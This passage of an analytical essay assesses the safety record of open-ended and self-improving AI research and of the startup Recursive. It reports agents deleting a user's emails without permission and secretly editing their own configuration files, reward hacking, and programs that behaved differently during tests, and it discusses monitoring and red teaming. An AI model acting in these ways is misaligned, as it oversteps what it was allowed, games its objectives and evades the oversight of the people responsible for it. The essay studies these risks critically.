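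The most serious gap is the missing work on avoiding forbidden results, which the 2020 agenda called selective discovery, because a search that reaches the real world can do harm the first time it tries something. Rainbow Teaming uses the same kind of grid that Ecoffet and colleagues suggested for their harder benchmark, but it deliberately fills the dangerous cells instead of avoiding them. Researchers could quite easily adapt it to test selective discovery. They could set the search to find working prompts for half of the grid and count how often it produces one that belongs in the other half.

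Some of these proposals probably have no matching study because the field moved from simulated walkers to language models soon after 2020, and researchers carried over the proposals that were easiest to adapt. Cost doesn't explain the gap, since the two-simulator test with POET, for example, would have been inexpensive even in 2020.

### The critics' case

Sheth and colleagues also think much of the work remains to be done. In the 2026 ICML version of their 2025 position paper, they call research on safety and open-endedness "under-explored" and ask for benchmarks designed for open-ended systems, six years after the 2020 agenda proposed some. This is indirect evidence about whether the agenda was taken up, but it carries some weight because Lehman, who co-wrote the agenda, discussed the paper with them and would probably have mentioned a suitable benchmark if he had known of one.

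Besides arguing that safety certificates can expire, they argue that guidance which controls a system at the start may stop working as the agents and their surroundings change. They also argue that an open-ended process has no stated objective to check, so the values of its products come to depend on whatever the process happens to encourage, which can keep shifting. They add that small early differences cascade, making it hard to repeat a run and find out why something dangerous appeared.

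The ICML version supports this with reports from 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people give access to their accounts. In one case, the agent's working memory filled up, and the process that condensed it dropped the user's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then started deleting the user's emails. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had changed.

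The email case is a weak example, because an agent with an ordinary task lost an instruction and the search for novelty played no part. The configuration file is a much stronger example, because the agent altered the text that was supposed to guide it. Sheth and colleagues present both as early signs and don't claim that either agent was fully open-ended.

#### Their remedies

They propose, among other things:

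- monitoring in layers, where cheap automated checks cover everything and pass worrying cases to more capable reviewers
- budgets that limit how complex or how new each product may be compared with the last
- alignment training that continues for as long as the system keeps changing
- red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) aimed at the whole process as it runs, not at a fixed model
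- mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems, and funders who press open-endedness researchers to address safety

This is far more detailed than Clune's four sentences in 2019, and it covers governance, which the 2020 agenda mostly left out. But few of the remedies would pass the test for a concrete mitigation. The budgets have no numbers, and nobody says how capable a system must be before it needs an audit. Some of the 2020 proposals were more specific, naming the program to use and what to measure. A complexity budget could become a real safeguard if a team set an explicit limit, such as stopping the run for review whenever an agent changes more than 200 lines of its parent's code.

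The paper is also inconsistent about what developers should do. Early on, it says that they must address the risks "before further development". Near the end, it says that it isn't arguing for broad constraints on development. The later position is easier to defend, but it would require much less of a company like Recursive.

#### The best answer to them

Clune's argument about open-ended testing offers a good reply to this critique, though his essay doesn't mention it. If a system can fail in ways nobody anticipated, tests written in advance will miss some failures, so the tester has to be open-ended too. Rainbow Teaming supports this, because the fixed test put the retrained model's weakness at 0.3%, while the new search put it at 39%.

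Sheth and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Rainbow Teaming as a useful application and suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system they monitor. But they argue that finding weaknesses in some models doesn't remove the need to study how open-ended systems fail.

The central question is whether a tester can keep up with a changing system. The three tools provide little evidence on this because the systems they tested did not change. Researchers could test it directly by letting an agent improve itself for many generations, searching each generation for weaknesses, and counting the failures that were discovered only later. If the share of missed failures grew from one generation to the next, that would support the critics' view.

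### How the advocates compare with other researchers

Judging the advocates' warnings fairly requires comparing them with what other researchers write. The largest source for comparison is the set of statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required in 2020 on each paper's broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 of them. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, as did 25% of theoretical papers. On average, statements used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

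*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports a close reading of 300 such statements. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs or working life in 6%, though the statements often mentioned these as benefits. Some statements described no negative consequences at all. Others praised the work at length and ended with a short caveat, such as that any method of this type might have military uses.

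The clearest figure for remedies comes from computer security. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. (They have since revised the audit, which now includes papers from 2026.) They found that 57% of the papers recognised that people could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to these agents. 91% described how they had protected the experiment itself. Ethics statements in AI music research seem no better. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) concludes that researchers underuse them and often fail to engage with the ethics of their work when they do write them.

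The advocates do well on the length and detail of their safety discussions. Clune gave safety a whole section in 2019, and the 2020 agenda is entirely about it. Their coverage of misuse is much more ordinary. Of the nine main texts that discuss dangers, from the 2019 proposal to the 2026 essay, five (56%) plainly mention deliberate misuse, almost the same share as in the security audit. Only the *Science* paper clearly offers countermeasures that would protect the public, though the Darwin Gödel Machine paper's plan for a restricted release might also count. That puts the share offering such countermeasures at 11% or 22%, compared with 15% in the audit.

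The close match between these numbers means little. With nine texts, changing one judgement moves the result by 11 percentage points, and the nine include a policy paper and a personal essay. The security papers describe tools for attack, so misuse was hard to overlook, while many NeurIPS papers were pure theory. The counts also cover only what researchers wrote, which can differ from what they did. For example, the first AI Scientist paper recommended sandboxing, but its own experiments mostly lacked it.

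## What leading researchers have said and done since 2019

A joint paper records what its authors agreed to publish, which can be more or less than any one of them believes. Clune has also written about the dangers as sole author, but the public record for Lehman, Stanley, Ecoffet, Rocktäschel and Hughes consists mostly of joint work. The biggest change since 2019 is that two of these six, Clune and Rocktäschel, have co-founded a company to build the technology.

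### Signatures

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. None of the six is among the first 50 names, which run from Geoffrey Hinton to Dan Hendrycks, but hundreds of people signed further down, and some of the six may be among them. Even if none of them signed, that would reveal little about their views, because people don't sign for many reasons, including not having been asked.

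Clune has publicly made a stronger claim than the statement, which says only that the risk deserves priority. According to the University of Oxford, the *Science* paper he co-wrote says there is "a very real chance" that unchecked AI could end in huge loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Seven of the first 50 people on the list were his co-authors.

Signatures are also a poor guide to what people will do, because people who want to stop building AI can sign the sentence, and so can people who want to build it carefully. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed while running companies that build some of the most capable AI systems, and all three companies kept building them.

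### What the other five have published

Ecoffet has the clearest record of moving into safety research. He was first author of the 2020 agenda, and he and Lehman also wrote *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, about how an agent should act when nobody knows which ethical theory is correct. He later joined Clune's group at OpenAI. In December 2023 he co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Clune's CV still lists Ecoffet at OpenAI in 2026. None of this shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

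In *Machine Love* (2023), Lehman argued that software tends to optimise for what people want in the moment, at the expense of what helps them flourish. His discussions with Sheth and colleagues about their critique suggest that he is still engaged with the safety of open-ended systems, though he may not agree with it.

Before leading the 2024 paper, Hughes co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which considers how AI that is good at cooperating might help groups collude against outsiders. In 2025 he co-wrote, with many others, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, about failures that arise when AI systems interact. He made his reassuring comparison with raising children in a short talk the same year. The comparison differs a lot in tone from the report, as short talks and long reports usually do.

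Rocktäschel worked on Rainbow Teaming and on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Rocktäschel has therefore helped to test debate, which he, Hughes and colleagues put forward as a possible remedy in their 2024 paper.

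His public case for Recursive is harder to reconcile with that paper. The Decoder reports that he draws on the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point where knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it. Recursive aims to break through this barrier by fully automating science. In 2024, Rocktäschel and his co-authors described much the same condition as a danger, because people can't oversee a system if they no longer understand what it produces. Automation might also help people absorb new knowledge, which would make the two positions compatible, but only if the explanations keep up with the discoveries.

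The 2017 essay, with its hope for "gentle cooperation", is still the main document for Stanley's views. A later paper by Stanley, Clune, Lehman and Akarsh Kumar bears on Clune's 2019 warning that a search would probably produce something less readable than the alternatives. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that people had evolved on the Picbreeder website with networks conventionally trained to draw the same pictures. The evolved networks were tidier inside. In one that drew a skull, changing a single connection could open or close the mouth. The result suggests that Clune's fear may not apply to every open-ended search, although small picture-drawing networks are a long way from general AI and people chose every picture on Picbreeder.

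### Clune's position in 2019 and 2026

| Question | Clune's 2019 proposal | Clune's 2026 essay and Recursive's launch page |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious? | Yes, with four specific to AI-GAs | Yes, but mostly in general terms |
| Do the benefits outweigh them? | Yes | Yes |
| Which path will be fastest? | Highly uncertain | Self-improving AI with open-ended algorithms, according to the company |
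| Could success come suddenly? | Yes, but probably not soon, and signs would come first | Not discussed |
| What about suffering agents? | Asks whether people should ban searches that cause suffering | Not discussed |
| What should worried researchers do? | Talk to safety researchers and do safety research | Help to build the technology safely |

Clune's overall verdict has stayed the same, and he still takes the risks seriously. In his 2026 essay, he says he has lost sleep over them and tells worried readers "I am one of you". He respects people who refuse to work on the technology. But he now describes the risks in less detail. In 2019 he explained how a runaway process might start and how competition might produce deceitful agents. In 2026 he says that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and surprising, and cites his earlier papers for the rest. That's reasonable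 in a short essay, but readers who don't follow the citations won't learn what could go wrong.

Confidence in the method has grown. In 2019 Clune argued that AI-GAs deserved investment even if they probably wouldn't get there first, whereas Recursive states on its launch page that open-ended self-improvement will be the fastest path. The company's eight founders were using that page to attract money and staff, so it may overstate Clune's own view.

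Clune did a good deal of safety work between the two texts. According to his CV, in 2023 he spoke privately with the US Senate majority leader about regulating AI and gave feedback on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety gave him computing resources worth 423,101 Canadian dollars for safety research. He chaired the AI trust and safety committee of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, until 2025. In 2025 and 2026 he advised LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a safer kind of AI. He co-founded Recursive in January 2026. These dates don't show that he changed his mind about the danger, since he may have changed only how he responds to it.

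#### What became of "unlikely soon"

Clune's essay neither repeats nor withdraws his two reassurances from 2019 about a sudden start. The launch page makes "unlikely soon" hard to rely on, because it says Recursive is "confident it is time to massively scale up" safe, open-ended, self-improving AI. The page doesn't reveal Clune's forecast, since a founder could believe this and still think success is ten years away. But his 2019 judgement was about a field short of money and computing power, so it doesn't automatically apply to a company with plenty of both.

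Clune's expectation that signs of progress would come first has held up better, since automated systems can now do some publishable AI research and there has been no runaway progress. By his reasoning, though, precautions become urgent once such signs appear.

In the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Clune and his co-authors wrote that their work so far had never been unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be. Four Recursive employees worked on the paper with him, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, the company's lead investor. A year after the paper, Recursive wanted to scale up massively. Its launch page includes the word "safe" but doesn't explain why larger versions would now be safe.

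### What public words reveal about private judgement

Public statements are good evidence of what people are willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of how worried they are. None of the six gives a probability of catastrophe in these texts, and a researcher who privately puts it at 1% could write the same sentences about "tremendous risks" as one who puts it at 20%.

Clune thought the 2019 warnings might hurt his career, which is a reason to think they were sincere. The motives behind the 2026 essay are harder to judge. It defends a company in which he presumably owns a share, and it invites safety-minded people to work on the technology. A founder who calls his own product dangerous gives critics something to quote, but he can also make the technology sound powerful, which investors may like. So neither the warning nor the optimism can be taken purely at face value, though a financial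 interest doesn't make either of them false.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Stanley, for example, may think about catastrophe constantly but prefer not to write about it. Decisions that cost a company money, such as delaying a release after a bad test, would be better evidence of concern than another essay.

### Recursive's first year

Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* that Recursive had about 20 people in April 2026. The $500 million was an early figure, and when the company came out of stealth in May, it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs it. GV, one of its investors, credits the founders with a "commitment to safety", but investors usually praise people they have just funded.

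Recursive's launch page has two sentences specifically on safety. They say that the company will "prioritize safety" throughout and that it must make sure the system helps humanity flourish by maximising benefits while reducing risks. In his essay, Clune adds that Recursive will scale its safety work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. None of these promises is specific enough for anyone to show that the company had broken it.

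#### The June results

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks:

- In NanoChat Autoresearch, it had to train the best small language model it could in five minutes on one chip. It cut the error score from 0.9372 to 0.9109, which amounts to reaching a given quality about 1.3 times faster.
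- In the NanoGPT Speedrun, it trained a small language model to a fixed standard in 77.5 seconds. The previous record was 79.7.
- In SOL-ExecBench, it rewrote 235 low-level programs for graphics chips. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is an estimate of the best the hardware could do.

The first of these is the most impressive. The rival score came from a public project with dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive also started its system from a deliberately naive design, and it still reached 0.9344, slightly better than the public project. The company cautions that the underlying models' training data may already have included many of the published tricks.

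Socher later described the results less carefully. In the announcement of a $410 million cloud-computing deal, Amazon (2026) quotes him as saying that the system "can outperform years of human optimization". But people had done nearly all of the optimising on the speedrun. They had cut the time from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds, and the system set a record by cutting another 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%.

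The June report also describes Recursive's most concrete safeguard. Before the system counts an apparent gain, it checks for reward hacks, which are tricks that raise a score without doing the job. The company removed some minor hacks from the rival entry before comparing scores, and it released material from the runs so that outsiders can check some of this. But Recursive chose these benchmarks partly because their scoring is clear and can be hardened against cheating, so the results don't show how well the checks would work on a vaguer goal.

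#### Flint

Recursive released Flint, its laptop coding model, in October. *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built it in under four months, and that the company's research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part. For instance, the machine searched for a network design that would run fast on a laptop, and found a way to compress the finished model while losing at most 0.7 points on average across the benchmarks. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, claims a little more than the company does.

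This is AI helping people build a different AI. Recursive aims to create a research process that improves with each model it produces, and it calls Flint a starting point. The release doesn't show that a stronger model has yet improved the Eureka Machine itself, which is the step that would make the process self-improving.

Lichtenberg reports that Socher hopes releasing Flint will dispel some fears "because people can see". People can study Flint, but the fears are mostly about the system that does the research, and a model that runs on a laptop reveals fairly little about that system. The main comparison in the announcement uses six benchmarks of coding and following instructions, none of which tests whether Flint would help somebody break into a computer.

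### Socher's case that people will stay in control

In December 2026, Socher argued that people can control self-improving AI. One of his two reasons was that, inside the company's environments, "we define the rewards", as well as the worlds in which the AI improves itself. He thinks that is enough control.

The 2020 agenda by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman is largely about how a reward can produce something its designer never wanted. Socher gave an example. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, the quickest method is to build a million bots that call the hotline and give top ratings. If the company then insists on real customers, the AI offers each caller a $1,000 gift certificate.

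In Socher's favour, the designer noticed the problem and tried again, which is how engineers normally fix things. This works when a failure is easy to see and does little harm. A company will quickly spot a bill for thousands of gift certificates, but it is much less likely to spot an agent that has learned to behave well only when someone is checking, like the Avida programs that stopped reproducing during tests.

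Socher also complained that disaster stories have "incredible creativity for the attacker side" and none for the defenders, which is a fair criticism of some of them. Defenders will have AI too, and Rainbow Teaming is an example of how they can use it. But someone has to build and run the defences before a dangerous system arrives, so his complaint is a reason to specify what those defences are.

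#### Will customers pull the plug?

His second reason is capitalism. A company that has spent billions on an AI and finds it "fundamentally misaligned" will switch it off, because nobody wants to pay for a product that doesn't do what they ask. Lichtenberg points out that this assumes someone *can* switch it off.

Companies do sometimes act this way. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages, which embarrassed the company. But oil companies sold leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century, until regulators rather than customers put an end to it. They kept selling it because it worked well in engines and the damage fell on everyone who breathed the fumes.

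A simple model separates the two cases. Suppose a system earns its owner a profit $P$ and causes total harm $H$, of which the owner bears a share $s$. On commercial grounds alone, the owner switches it off only if

$$sH>P,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H>\frac{P}{s}.$$

If the profit is $1 billion and the owner bears a tenth of the harm, the harm has to exceed $10 billion before the owner has a financial reason to stop. The owner's share, $s$, will rise if customers bear some of the harm and can leave, or if there are liability laws, which Clune and his *Science* co-authors asked for. The argument therefore works best alongside the sort of regulation that companies often resist. It doesn't work for a disaster too large or too quick for anyone to react to.

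It also covers misalignment better than misuse. Socher accepts that an AI will get better and better at hacking if a customer asks it to hack, and calls this "a major issue".

Flint also complicates the argument, because Recursive released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone keep and adapt them. If somebody found a serious fault, the company could publish a corrected version but couldn't switch off existing copies. That probably matters little for Flint, which runs on a laptop and needs more guidance than the larger commercial models, but it would matter for a much stronger open model.

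### Thresholds, audits and stopping rules

As of early December 2026, Recursive had no publicly known risk threshold, outside audit or stopping rule. The company may have internal rules, but outsiders can't judge them or tell whether it follows them.

Part of the explanation is the lack of an accepted standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, notes that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work with developers and governments to set "actionable risk thresholds" and develop ways to monitor systems and escalate concerns. The initiative began with a grant of $875,000, while Recursive has raised more than 700 times as much. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses the earlier question of how to tell true self-improvement from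 routine AI development.

Other groups have still proposed limits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper acknowledges that it's unclear what counts as meaningful approval. Recursive's plans come close to crossing this red line, since Pratty describes the aim as a system that improves "without human involvement". The company could comply by having people approve each new version, but it would have to state that it does so.

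The same paper lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose published safety policies cover AI that improves AI. OpenAI's 2025 policy, one of the more measurable, set a critical threshold at models that deliver a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The company said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Companies can revise such policies or interpret them generously, but publishing them lets outsiders know what was promised.

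Recursive's June results are far from a sustained fivefold speed-up. But Socher said in July that the system's advantage "will compound". If each round of research made training 1.3 times faster, as on NanoChat, and the gains multiplied, seven rounds would be enough to pass fivefold:

$$1.3^{6}\approx4.8,\qquad 1.3^{7}\approx6.3.$$

The comparison is loose, because training a tiny model faster isn't the same as producing a new generation of large ones, and later gains are usually harder to find. But it shows why Socher's remark that self-improvement is "on a spectrum" and not a "one-off switch" is only somewhat reassuring. Steady improvement can still pass a threshold within a few rounds if the gains compound.

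A young company whose best-known product runs on a laptop arguably doesn't need the same rules as OpenAI yet. That would justify a high threshold, which Recursive could easily publish because it already measures its own speed-ups. Without a threshold, the promise to scale up safety work "as needed" leaves the decision to people with a strong commercial reason to think it isn't needed yet.

Clune has also endorsed the *Science* paper's recommendation that a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. The recommendation was meant for larger companies, but a third of Recursive's $650 million would be about $217 million. If the company published the share it spends on these areas, outsiders could judge how much priority it gives safety.
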